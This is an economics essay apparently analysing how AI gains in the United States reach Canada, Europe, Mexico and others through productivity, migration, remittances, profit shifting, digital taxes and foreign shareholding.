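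Data centres also raise output per hour. When an AI developer spends $1 billion on computing to train a model, statisticians treat the model as an investment, like a new factory. The spending enters American GDP before any customer has used the model, and since data centres need few staff, it adds a great deal of output and hardly any hours. TFP would rise much less, because it allows for the extra capital. A Canadian accountant gains nothing from this part of American growth, and Canada could not match it by using AI better, only by hosting data centres or training models.

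According to TechInformed, a 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI with what later happened in their industries. The paper found no consistent match.

An effect should appear first in software. Developers around the world uploaded 78% more code changes to GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, in early 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of American software developers in March was only about 4% higher. The amount of useful software each developer produces has almost certainly grown by less than 70%, because AI agents upload many small changes and people abandon many of the projects, but some of the increase is probably real.

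### Gains in the neighbouring economies

As of early 2026, there is no sign of a measurable national gain from AI in Canada, Britain or Germany. The executives, some of them British and German, mostly reported no effect, and the best Canadian study found no effect attributable to AI alone.

Li and Liu compared Canadian firms of similar size, age, industry and capital, and found that those using AI produced 16.8% more per worker. Many of the AI users were already more productive before they adopted it, and accounting for that cut the advantage to 10.2%. Accounting also for research, cloud computing, data analytics, robots and staff training cut it to 5.1%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. AI users' productivity also did not grow significantly faster in the short term.

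This is weak evidence against a gain today. The data come from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when AI in business mostly meant prediction software that a firm had to build or adapt. The study's last step may also remove too much. If a firm trains its staff and moves its data to the cloud to use AI, some of what the study credits to training and cloud computing is a return on AI. The study is more useful for showing how misleading a simple comparison can be, and vendors' surveys often rely on such comparisons.

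Executives expect much larger gains over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% on average across the four countries. American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year. If executives are right, the productivity gap between the United States and its neighbours will widen slightly, even though their firms have similar tools. Executives also expect to employ 0.7% fewer people, so output would rise by only 0.8%. A country's income would grow by the full 1.4% only if the people who lost those jobs found equally productive work elsewhere.

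Japan's developers uploaded 129% more code changes in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 78% increase globally. This may be the clearest sign that frontier AI is changing how people work in a neighbouring economy, although it has the same weakness as the other GitHub figures.

### Whether firms have to reorganise first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where anyone can check the answer and open-ended ones where checking is hard.

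Evidence from Canada and from the computer boom of 1995 to 2005 fits this view. In Canada, AI use followed earlier investment in data and equipment, and AI by itself added little. During the computer boom, European firms had the machines but gained less from them than American firms did. If the pattern holds, Canada and much of Europe will gain slowly however good the models become, and better access to frontier models won't help them much.

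The opposing argument is that firms can adopt AI agents more easily than they adopted computers. A firm that bought computers in 1995 had to redesign jobs around them. An agent that can do a whole task, such as closing a month's accounts, can replace an outside contractor, and firms already know how to use contractors. Agents spread through software development far faster than earlier technologies did. The number of code changes that agents submitted for approval on GitHub each month rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. AI use in South Korea and Japan also rose when the models learned the local language, which suggests that the models' ability sometimes determines how fast use grows.

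However, software is the easiest case for agents because a developer can run tests to see whether the code works. A Toronto insurer that hands claims to an agent can't easily tell whether the agent refused the right ones, and a regulator will hold the insurer responsible for the agent's mistakes. The insurer has to decide which files the agent may open, which decisions need a person and who is accountable for errors. That is still reorganisation, though probably less than redesigning every job. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly checking gets easier for work without a clear right answer.

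If agents turn out to need little reorganisation, the neighbours with weak management and old systems have the most to gain, because these weaknesses would hold them back less. But a firm that uses an American agent instead of retraining its own staff also keeps paying an American supplier for the work.

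## Migration, remote work and remittances

People in other countries can also share in the leader's gains by moving there or by working for its firms from home. Suppose a programmer in Toronto earns $100,000 a year at a Canadian company, and a firm in Seattle offers her $180,000 to move there or $140,000 to work remotely. If she works remotely, the extra $40,000 is Canadian income and Canada taxes it. If she moves, she earns $80,000 more, some of which goes on rent and health insurance, and Canada loses her taxes and whatever her colleagues were learning from her.

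A country's real income per head counts only its residents, so it leaves out the biggest gain from migration, which goes to the migrants. The people who stay gain if departures raise their wages, or if migrants send back knowledge or money.

### Inventors who leave

Patent applications list each inventor's address, so researchers can follow inventors across borders. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, used European patent records to find inventors who had moved between the EU and the United States. The study paired 1,345 of them with inventors from the same place who had the same experience and number of patents but never moved abroad. The two groups patented at similar rates before the move. Afterwards, the movers filed about 0.7 more applications a year, a rise of 33%. For those who went from the EU to the United States, the rise was 29%.

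Inventors may move because they already expect to do better in the new job, so Prato does not claim that moving caused the increase. The more important result for Europe is that applications by the movers' former collaborators who stayed at home rose by 16% a year compared with those by collaborators of inventors who never moved. The rise was 11% for former collaborators in the EU. Jean Calvignac, a French inventor who moved to an IBM site in North Carolina in 1998, kept working with some of his French colleagues and gained more than 100 new collaborators, about half of them in French labs. Some of the increase in applications may come from companies expanding transatlantic projects rather than from what the migrants learned.

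The EU sends more inventors to the United States than it receives from there. Patents filed by its emigrants equal about 7% of those filed by the inventors who stay, compared with about 1% for the United States. Prato modelled both economies to see whether the knowledge that flows back makes up for this loss. In the model, ending all migration between them would lower growth in both by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Doubling the number of American skilled-worker visas would eventually raise growth in both from about 1.2% to 1.25% a year, though the EU would innovate less and its productivity would dip for a while. A European tax cut that brought enough inventors home to end the net loss would raise the EU's growth for 25 years and lower it after that.

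These long-run results depend on the assumption that new technology from the leading economy eventually reaches the other one, so that both grow at the same rate. This may be less true of AI. If American companies keep their methods secret, or the US government limits foreign access, a French researcher who moves to San Francisco could add to American growth but do much less for Europe's.

Evidence from India is less encouraging. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, examined about 800 American patents held by inventors in India. They compared each earlier patent these inventors cited with a similar one they could have cited but didn't. A patent was 81% more likely to be the cited one if one of its inventors lived in India, but only 14% more likely if one of them had an Indian surname and lived abroad.

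In the paper's model, emigration can improve a country's access to knowledge only if the second figure is above 100%. On average, then, India lost access to knowledge when inventors left. It also lost its best inventors, since patents by those who later emigrated received 18 citations on average, compared with about 2 for other inventors' patents. Among the most cited 5% of Indian patents, however, the advantage of having an Indian inventor abroad was about 100%, and the advantage of having one in India was too small to distinguish from chance, though this group contains only 38 patents.

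The two studies are compatible because Prato followed people who had worked with an emigrant in person, whereas Agrawal and colleagues counted anyone abroad with an Indian surname. An emigrant's close colleagues may gain a lot while other inventors at home lose a useful neighbour.

AI know-how may travel with workers more than earlier computer skills did. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tracked AI workers moving among 16,000 American firms between 2010 and 2023. Firms that hired them became more productive when the workers' previous employers had invested heavily in AI. The effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology, but it appeared only when the previous employer had few layers of management and experimented a lot. If this holds across borders, a researcher who returns to London or Toronto from a San Francisco start-up could contribute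 more to the local industry than a returning programmer did in the 1990s. But the data cover only moves within the United States, mostly from before companies started using generative AI.

### Wages of the people who stay

When workers leave, those who remain become scarcer and can ask for higher wages. *Emigration and wages in source countries* (Mishra, 2007) measured this effect in Mexico, where emigrants to the United States grew from about 3% of the Mexican labour force in 1970 to 16% in 2000. Mishra grouped Mexican men by schooling and work experience, then compared wage changes in groups that lost many workers with those in groups that lost few. When emigration shrank a group by 10%, its average wage rose by about 4%. By this estimate, the average Mexican worker earned 8% more in 2000 than they would have without the emigration since 1970.

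Workers who stayed in Mexico gained the equivalent of 5.9% of GDP from emigration, while owners of land and capital lost 6.4%. The net loss of 0.5% of GDP was about half of officially recorded remittances in 2000. Wages rose most for people with 12 to 15 years of schooling, because a much larger share of them left, so emigration probably made Mexican wages more unequal.

The calculation holds Mexico's stock of capital fixed, so it probably overstates the wage gain from emigration. IZA World of Labor's *Does emigration increase the wages of non-emigrants in sending countries?* points out that investors may take their money elsewhere when there are fewer workers to operate the machinery. Real wages in Mexico also fell between 1970 and 2000, so emigration at best softened the decline.

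If AI makes American firms more productive and they hire more people from Mexico, Mexican wages could rise even if Mexican firms never use AI. But the gain depends on American firms wanting the workers and the American government letting them in.

### Free movement between American states

Migration helped narrow income gaps between American states, which have no border controls between them. *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (Ganong and Shoag, 2017) found that the gap in income per head between rich and poor states shrank by about 1.8% a year from 1880 to 1980. People moved from poor states to rich ones, which held down wages in the rich states and raised them in the poor ones. Between 1990 and 2010 the gap closed less than half as fast, and there was no longer net migration to the richer states.

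Ganong and Shoag blame housing costs. The table shows how much more lawyers and janitors earned in the New York area than in the Deep South.

| | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, before housing costs | 38% | 46% |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | 39% | 39% |
| Janitors, before housing costs | 84% | 28% |
| Janitors, after housing costs | 70% | −7% |

Lawyers can still become better off by moving to New York, but janitors no longer can. Highly educated people kept moving to rich states, while less educated people started to leave them.

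To test whether housing rules caused the slowdown in convergence, Ganong and Shoag counted court cases about land use in each state. Convergence slowed after 1985 only in states that were already inclined to restrict building in the 1960s. Other changes since 1980, such as technology that favours educated workers, may also have contributed, but they don't easily explain why convergence slowed only in those states.

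Even free movement closes income gaps slowly. In the earlier example, ten years of unequal growth left a neighbour with 66% of the leader's income per head. If the gap then closed by 1.8% a year, the neighbour would reach about 71% after another ten years, assuming the leader had stopped pulling ahead.

National borders restrict migration much more than high rents in New York do. Visa systems also tend to admit skilled workers and turn away less skilled ones. A neighbour may therefore lose many of its most skilled workers without the broad migration that once raised wages in poor American states.

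### When the United States restricts entry

The main American visa for skilled foreign workers is the H-1B, which an employer applies for on the worker's behalf. Companies can together get up to 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and a lottery decides who gets them when applications exceed the limit.

In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied how American multinationals responded. According to NBER's summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring*, firms that had relied heavily on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign subsidiaries by 27% more than firms that had not. Glennon got the same result using the lotteries of later years, in which some firms lost more applicants than others by chance. According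 to the Cato Institute (2020), the effect was strongest in research-intensive firms whose services could be provided from abroad.

Most of the new jobs went to Canada, India and China. Canada's tax revenue and local spending rise when an American company opens an office in Vancouver, though the profits belong to the American parent. Some of the jobs may go to foreigners who came to Canada because they couldn't get into the United States. That helps the Canadian economy, but it doesn't directly raise the pay of people who already lived there.

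Canadians face fewer obstacles to working in the United States, because the North American trade agreement has let Canadian and Mexican professionals in certain occupations, including engineering, work there with no annual limit on their number. So although limits on H-1B visas have pushed American jobs towards Canada, they have done little to stop Canadians from leaving.

Open visas can also help the sending country, even if most people never use them. Marginal Revolution's *Mimetic desire and India’s IT growth* (2023) quotes a paper by Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, who modelled the H-1B programme's effects on the US and India. The chance of an American job drew Indians into computer science, and many stayed in India, which helped move software production there. On average, workers in both countries gained. Together with Glennon's results, this suggests that visas help build skills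 abroad and that later restrictions send American jobs to the places with those skills.

### The $100,000 fee and Canada's response

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. For a worker earning $150,000 a year on a three-year visa, the fee would add 22% to the employer's wage bill. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, struck the fee down (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

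By early October a California judge had also thrown out the policies that federal agencies used to apply the fee. The agencies had skipped required rule-making procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The administration could therefore try again by following those procedures. Separately, in December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that gives better-paid jobs a higher chance in the H-1B lottery.

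Canada has tried to attract the people these policies discourage. In 2023 it offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States, and applicants filled every place within two days. In its November 2025 budget, the federal government promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. It was also sharply cutting the number of temporary residents it admits, so Canada has become more selective overall.

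It is too early to know whether the fee changed where AI researchers work, because it was in force for only about nine months and patents and papers take longer than that to appear. It probably mattered little to the most sought-after researchers. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered some of them packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025, and people with exceptional records can use a different visa that the fee didn't cover. The fee probably mattered much more to new graduates whom start-ups wanted to hire from abroad. If Glennon's results still hold, some larger firms that needed such graduates will have hired them in Canada instead.

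### Money sent home

Remittances, the money migrants send to their families, link a country's income to jobs abroad. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Jagged Global Economy* that remittances also expose countries to AI's effects on foreign workers.

Murugan and colleagues first estimate each country's direct exposure to AI. They take scores from the International Labour Organization for how much AI could do or speed up in each type of job. To produce these scores, researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland to rate a sample of tasks, had experts adjust the ratings, and trained a model to extend them to other tasks. A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

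national exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the country's workers in the occupation × the occupation's score)

A country's exposure is the average score of its workers' jobs. If 60% of workers had jobs that scored 0.4 and the rest had jobs that scored 0.15, exposure would be 0.30. Across 141 countries, it ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Ireland scores 0.331, Britain 0.329, the United States 0.323, Japan 0.316 and Mexico 0.264. Canada has no score because it lacks comparable job data.

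High exposure can mean higher productivity, lost jobs or both. The share of people who work in offices explains 91% of the variation in the exposure measure between countries. The measure predicts how much each country uses AI, but adds almost nothing to a prediction based on income and the share of office workers.

Tajikistan is the main example of indirect exposure to AI. Its direct exposure score is only 0.222 because many of its workers farm or do manual jobs. But remittances equalled 47.9% of its GDP in 2024, and most of the money comes from Russia, which scores 0.298. When Murugan and colleagues account for remittances, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300, above those of about three quarters of countries. Exposure also rises in 17 of the 18 other countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP.

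The adjustment seems too strong. The new score is about equal to the average exposure of the countries that send the money, as if Tajiks had no other income. Remittances aren't part of Tajikistan's GDP, and they make up about a third of the two combined. Weighting the two sources of income by their shares gives a score of about 0.25, near the middle of the 141 countries.

Migrants also do different jobs from the average worker in their host country. A Tajik builder's job in Moscow is much less exposed to chatbots than a Russian accountant's.

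### What this means for Mexico

Mexico received $52 billion in remittances from the United States in 2021, about 4% of its GDP. Weighting this money by income in the same way would raise Mexico's exposure only from 0.264 to about 0.266. Even this small increase is probably an overestimate, because many Mexicans in the United States work in construction, farming, restaurants and cleaning, where current AI does little.

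If weaker American demand for Mexican workers cut remittances by a quarter, Mexican families would lose about 1% of GDP, as much as Mexico would gain from AI over ten years in the OECD team's central scenario. The risk is far greater in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances are about 25% of GDP and more than four fifths come from the United States. A one-quarter drop in remittances from the United States would cost these countries about 5% of GDP.

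AI could also increase remittances. In the IMF team's model, AI raises wages throughout the American economy. If AI makes office work cheaper but roofing still has to be done by people, Mexican roofers in Texas could earn more and send more home. Building data centres also creates work for electricians and construction crews.

### Will AI reduce demand for foreign workers?

Some writers expect AI to close these channels. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* contends that if machines make human labour much less valuable, rich countries will lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants. It says some highly skilled immigrants, and perhaps care workers, would still be in demand. Even if AI replaced only office workers at first, many of them would look for manual jobs and compete with immigrants.

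This follows if automation goes far enough, and IMF workshop participants also thought migration to rich countries would probably fall. It applies less to the next few years, because robots still can't do most of the physical work that Mexican migrants do. Immigration enforcement is a more immediate threat to the migrants' jobs.

Remote work is more vulnerable because work done entirely on a computer is a natural target for AI agents. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) argues that AI could block one route out of poverty, selling call centre work, data entry and claims processing to rich countries. It cites a forecast that India will lose about half a million such jobs over three years.

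That figure is a forecast, and it is hard to tell how far the change has gone. Murugan and colleagues cite early studies that link AI to lower employment in exposed jobs, but note that the data can't yet show broad effects on wages or employment across countries.

If AI lets call centre staff resolve 15% more issues an hour, as it did in one large call centre, companies need about 13% fewer people to handle the same number of issues. But companies may replace their most expensive staff first, or move the remaining work somewhere cheaper. Call centres in poorer countries could then keep growing for a while even as the industry shrinks.

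Mexico's call centres often work in both Spanish and English, and they lose some of their advantage as AI gets better at both languages. The Canadian subsidiaries of American technology companies do more complex work, but much of it is programming, which AI agents do well. An American firm that can't get a visa for a programmer used to have good reason to open an office in Vancouver. It may now give the work to agents and the engineers it already has in Seattle.

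## Who owns and taxes the profits

An American firm that replaces its Vancouver programmers with AI agents stops paying their wages in Canada, and a Canadian firm that buys the same agents pays an American supplier for them. How much of that money other countries get back depends on where the supplier books the sale, which governments can tax it and who owns the supplier's shares.

### Following $100 from Canada

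Suppose a Canadian firm pays $100 to the Irish affiliate of an American company for an AI service that adds $150 to the firm's output. The affiliate sends $70 to its American parent for compute and a licence to sell the model, and pays Ireland 15% tax on the remaining $30.

| | Added to GDP | Added to GNI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $50 | $50 |
| Ireland | $30 | $4.50 |
| United States | $70 | $95.50 |

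Canada's GDP rises by only $50 because GDP excludes the value of imported inputs. Ireland's GDP rises by the affiliate's $30 of profit, but $25.50 of that belongs to the American parent after tax, so Irish residents gain only the $4.50 of tax.

The example leaves out American and Canadian taxes on the seller, and withholding taxes, which a government takes from payments as they leave the country. It also assumes that every shareholder is American and that the Irish affiliate has no staff. American tax would only move money from American shareholders to the American government, but Irish wages could raise Irish GNI. If the affiliate paid $5 to staff who would otherwise have had no work, its profit would fall to $25 and its tax to $3.75, and Irish GNI would rise by $8.75.

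Canada would gain the same $50 if the Irish affiliate kept $1 instead of $30, or if the Canadian firm bought directly from California. Under most tax treaties, a government can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base in the country, such as an office, and selling over the internet doesn't create one. Routing the sale through Ireland therefore costs the United States $4.50 and Canada nothing. Canada would gain more if the seller passed on more of its savings, if Canada taxed the sale, or if Canadians owned some of the seller's shares.

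### How companies shift profits

Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, describe three ways a company can shift profits to low-tax countries. It can set the prices its affiliates charge each other so that those in high-tax countries pay a lot and earn little. It can have a high-tax affiliate borrow from a low-tax one and deduct the interest. Or it can move intangible property, such as patents or algorithms, to a low-tax affiliate, which then collects royalties or sells to customers itself.

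AI suits the last method because most of the price of an AI service pays for the model rather than the computers that run it. Anthropic's gross margin is above 80% before deducting training costs and the share of revenue that goes to partners such as Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). If running the service in the example costs $20, the other $50 that the Irish affiliate sends to its parent is a licence fee. A fee of $30 would leave the affiliate with a profit of $50, and a fee of $79 would leave it with $1. The company could change the fee without moving its engineers or computers.

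Tax law limits how far a company can shift profits between countries by requiring its affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would, a rule called the arm's-length principle. Tax officials can check the price of a standard memory chip against the market. A licence for a company's best model is harder to price, because few unrelated companies buy anything similar. Anthropic's deals for Amazon and Google to resell its models may help, since they show what an independent distributor keeps from each sale.

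AI developers also have reasons not to shift profits. OpenAI had none to shift in 2025, when it made an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026). A company with such losses wants to keep them in the country where it expects to owe tax later. The United States also now taxes much of the income that companies earn by serving foreign customers from there at about 14%, slightly below the 15% that large groups pay in Ireland. And a company that moves valuable intellectual property out of the United States generally owes American tax on its value, which deters a company worth a trillion dollars much more than a start-up.

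### How much profit moves

The best-known estimate of profit shifting, *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022), compares profits with wages in foreign-owned and local firms. In most countries, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local firms by this measure. But in Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of profit for every $1 of wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents.

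Tørsløv and colleagues assumed that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in a tax haven would earn the same profit per dollar of wages as local firms. If local firms earn 50 cents per dollar of wages, foreign-owned firms that pay $10 billion in wages would normally earn $5 billion. If they report $80 billion, the other $75 billion counts as shifted. Across the havens, they estimated that companies shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of all the profits companies booked outside their home countries. American multinationals shifted about twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

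Gidron and colleagues estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion of profits in 2023, or 34% of foreign profits. Ireland received the most, with $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore. The share that American companies shifted fell from more than 50% in 2018, just after the United States cut its corporate tax rate, to 41% in 2023, while companies from other countries shifted more. Britain lost the equivalent of 23% of its corporate tax revenue, compared with 7% for the United States.

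Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have disputed figures of this size, arguing that American statistics on multinationals count some profits twice, once in the affiliate that earns them and again in the holding company that owns it. Tørsløv and colleagues replied that they used national accounts and official surveys of foreign-owned firms, which don't double count profits in this way. They also checked their total against the unusually large royalties, interest and management fees that flowed from high-tax countries to tax havens, which came to $649 billion in 2015.

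The assumption that foreign firms would earn no more than local ones is harder to defend. A drug factory near Cork that supplies the world would probably be more profitable than an Irish pub chain even if Ireland's tax rate were 30%. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in industry, capital and research spending don't explain the gap in profitability, but such broad measures can miss what makes one drug company more profitable than another.

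Irish tax receipts are a rough check on the $184 billion figure. At Ireland's standard rate of 12.5%, that much profit would bring in $23 billion. Foreign-owned companies paid Ireland about €20 billion ($22 billion) in 2023, so they did book profits of roughly the estimated size there. The tax figures can't show how much of that profit they would have booked in Ireland anyway.

The trend is also uncertain. *Global profit shifting, 1975-2019* (Wier and Zucman, 2022) found that the tax loss rose from 9% to 10% of global corporate tax revenue between 2015 and 2019. The newer series by Gidron and colleagues puts it at 8.4% in 2015 and 7.6% in 2023. Revisions of about a percentage point are as large as the changes policymakers want to measure.

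### Where AI companies book foreign sales

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to EU customers through Dublin. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the direct provider for EU users in February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland*. Very little profit stayed there. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a company with an average of 17 employees that acts as an agent for sales to customers. It therefore doesn't count the full price as its own revenue, and its American parent covers its costs plus a markup.

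OpenAI Ireland's retained profits grew by about €0.4 million that year, which implies Irish tax of around €60,000. At year-end it owed €27 million in VAT, the sales tax that EU customers pay. At a typical rate of 21%, that corresponds to nearly €130 million of sales, so OpenAI Ireland kept well under 1% of what customers paid. In the $100 example, the Irish affiliate would keep less than $1 and the rest would count as American GDP.

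In a job advertisement, Anthropic called Ireland its "primary billing entity" for the EU. It has also advertised for its first tax specialist in Europe, based in Dublin. Anthropic plans to add 200 jobs in Ireland by 2027, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). If each job paid €100,000, together they would pay €20 million a year, more than 300 times the tax on OpenAI Ireland's 2024 profit. The gain to Ireland would be smaller, though, because many of those people would otherwise have good jobs elsewhere in Dublin.

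Many customers buy access to AI models through another company rather than from the developer. Eastmoney's Chinese-language *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows About a Third of 2025 Revenue Came From Outside the US* (2026) reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. Amazon's cloud business sells to most European customers through a Luxembourg company, while Google's uses one in Dublin. Two French firms using the same Anthropic model could therefore be paying companies in different countries.

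### Ireland's accounts and its tax windfall

Irish GDP grew by about 25% in 2015, mainly because a few multinationals moved intellectual property and other assets there. Hardly anyone in Ireland became richer as a result. Ireland's statisticians responded by creating a new measure, modified GNI. In 2024 it was about €320 billion, compared with GDP of about €560 billion.

Ordinary GNI excludes foreign owners' profits, but it can still overstate Irish residents' income. Suppose the Irish affiliate in the example had also bought software from its parent and wrote off $30 of the cost each year. Its profit would be zero, so there would be no foreign income to subtract, and Irish GNI would rise by $30 even though no Irish resident earned anything. Modified GNI removes such write-offs, as well as the undistributed profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland.

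The tax receipts, by contrast, do benefit Irish residents. Ireland collected €7 billion of corporation tax in 2016, €28.1 billion in 2024 and €32.9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure, which excludes Apple's one-off payment of back taxes, was about €5,200 per resident. Foreign-owned multinationals paid €28.8 billion of the 2025 total.

A few companies pay most of Ireland's corporation tax. The ten largest corporate groups paid 59% of it in 2024, up from 32% in 2008, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's budget watchdog. Three of them, Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly, paid an estimated 46%, or about €13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). Two companies paid €11 billion between them.

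If one of those two moved its profits elsewhere, Ireland would lose about €5.5 billion, a fifth of its corporation tax and more than 5% of all its tax revenue. Cronin (2025) estimates in a Fiscal Council paper, *How might US tariffs and policy changes affect Ireland’s corporation tax receipts?*, that large American multinationals pay around three quarters of the country's corporation tax. The Irish budget therefore depends heavily on decisions made by American companies and Congress.

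Market analysts expect the two big technology companies to keep growing into 2026 at least, helped by strong demand for their latest products, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council. But Cronin warned, in comments reported by Gript, that the range of possible future technology profits is "very wide and highly uncertain" because it is unclear whether companies' heavy spending on AI will pay off. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud and office software, so Ireland already taxes some AI profits. A collapse in AI spending would hurt Ireland more than it would hurt a country that only uses AI.

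Ireland has started to save part of its corporation tax receipts. Since 2024 it has aimed to put 0.8% of GDP a year into a long-term investment fund. That is about €4.5 billion, only a sixth of the 2024 receipts.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The EU, Britain and Japan started applying the agreement in 2024.

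The rules set the order in which governments can claim the tax. In the example, Ireland's ordinary 12.5% rate raises $3.75 on the $30 of profit. Ireland then adds a domestic top-up of $0.75 to reach 15%. If a low-tax country doesn't collect the top-up, the country where the parent company is based can collect it. If neither does, other countries where the group has staff and buildings can divide it.

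American groups are now exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop for other countries, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. The exemption covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). It doesn't cancel domestic top-up taxes, according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*. Ireland can therefore still collect its full $4.50.

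The exemption matters if the seller moves the $30 to a country with no corporate tax. Under the original rules, countries such as Germany and South Korea could have shared the $4.50 if the group had staff there, but now the only other country with a claim on it is the United States.

The agreement followed American threats to raise taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes Congress thought unfair to American firms. Congress considered the increase in early 2025 and dropped it after the G7 countries accepted the principle of an exemption in June. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the renewed commitment to domestic top-up taxes as part of what other countries got in return.

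In a policy brief for an American campaign group, *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges judge the deal flawed but better than abandoning the tax. That seems right, but even the original version of the tax offered little to a country like Canada. Low-tax countries have the first claim on the extra tax, so most of the extra money from American technology companies was always likely to go to places like Ireland, where the 15% rate could bring in another €5 billion.

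### Taxes on digital sales

A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from customers in a country, whether or not the company has an office there or makes a profit. With a 3% tax on the $100 sale, the Irish affiliate would pay Canada $3. If the affiliate absorbed the tax, Canada's gain would rise to $53 and the American gain would fall to just under $93. If it raised its price to cover the tax, the Canadian firm would pay about $103 and Canada's gain would be back at $50. The outcome depends on how easily the customer could switch to another supplier.

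Governments had also negotiated a treaty to tax profits instead. It would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit that the very largest groups earn above 10% of revenue. If the AI company made a $30 profit on the $100 sale, Canada could have taxed $5 of it, which would have raised about $1.30 at Canadian rates. The treaty never came into force, and Canada enacted its own 3% digital services tax in 2024.

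The first payments under Canada's digital services tax were due on 30 June 2025 and would have covered revenue back to 2022. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Trump ended them again in October over an Ontario television advertisement about tariffs. Canada stopped collecting the tax and moved to repeal the law.

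Canada gave up fairly little money by dropping its digital services tax. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$35 per resident a year. The tax covered online marketplaces, advertising, social media and sales of user data, so it would have missed most AI subscriptions.

At the end of 2025 Britain was still collecting a 2% digital services tax, and France, Italy and Spain were collecting 3%. Britain's tax applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and it is unclear when a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine. Most governments would have to write new rules to tax AI sales properly, and would do so under the threat of American tariffs.

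AI companies can fairly object that they would owe a tax on revenue even when they made little or no profit. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A 3% tax on that revenue would take more than a quarter of the margin, and OpenAI would have owed the tax in a year when it lost money. But even if every foreign government charged Anthropic 3%, they would collect only about $670 million a year between them at that quarter's rate of revenue, if a third of it still comes from abroad.

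### Foreign shareholders

Countries can also receive AI profits by owning shares in the companies. Norway, the leading example, invests its oil revenue in a government fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in nearly all the big American technology companies. The fund made $184 billion in the first half of 2026, which *Norway Made $184 Billion In First Half* (McIntyre, 2026) attributes partly to Nvidia and Apple. That is about $32,000 for each of Norway's 5.7 million people, though much of it came from companies that have little to do with AI.

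Norway's GNI excludes that gain from rising share prices, because national accounts include the dividends that a small shareholder receives but not increases in the value of the shares. The accounts also credit direct investors with their share of reinvested profits, which is why the Irish affiliate's $25.50 counted as American income even if it stayed in Dublin. If AI companies keep reinvesting their profits, GNI will therefore understate how much small foreign shareholders gain. Norwegians benefit gradually, because the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year.

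Canada's main public pension fund, CPP Investments, managed more than C$700 billion in early 2025 and had nearly half of it in the United States. Foreigners owned about 18% of American shares in 2025, and they probably own a similar share of the leading AI developers. At the end of 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI, and Microsoft owned about 27%. If foreigners held 18% of Microsoft, these two stakes would give them about 16% of OpenAI, before counting other investors such as Abu Dhabi's MGX. A reasonable estimate is that foreigners own 15% to 20% of the profits from American AI.

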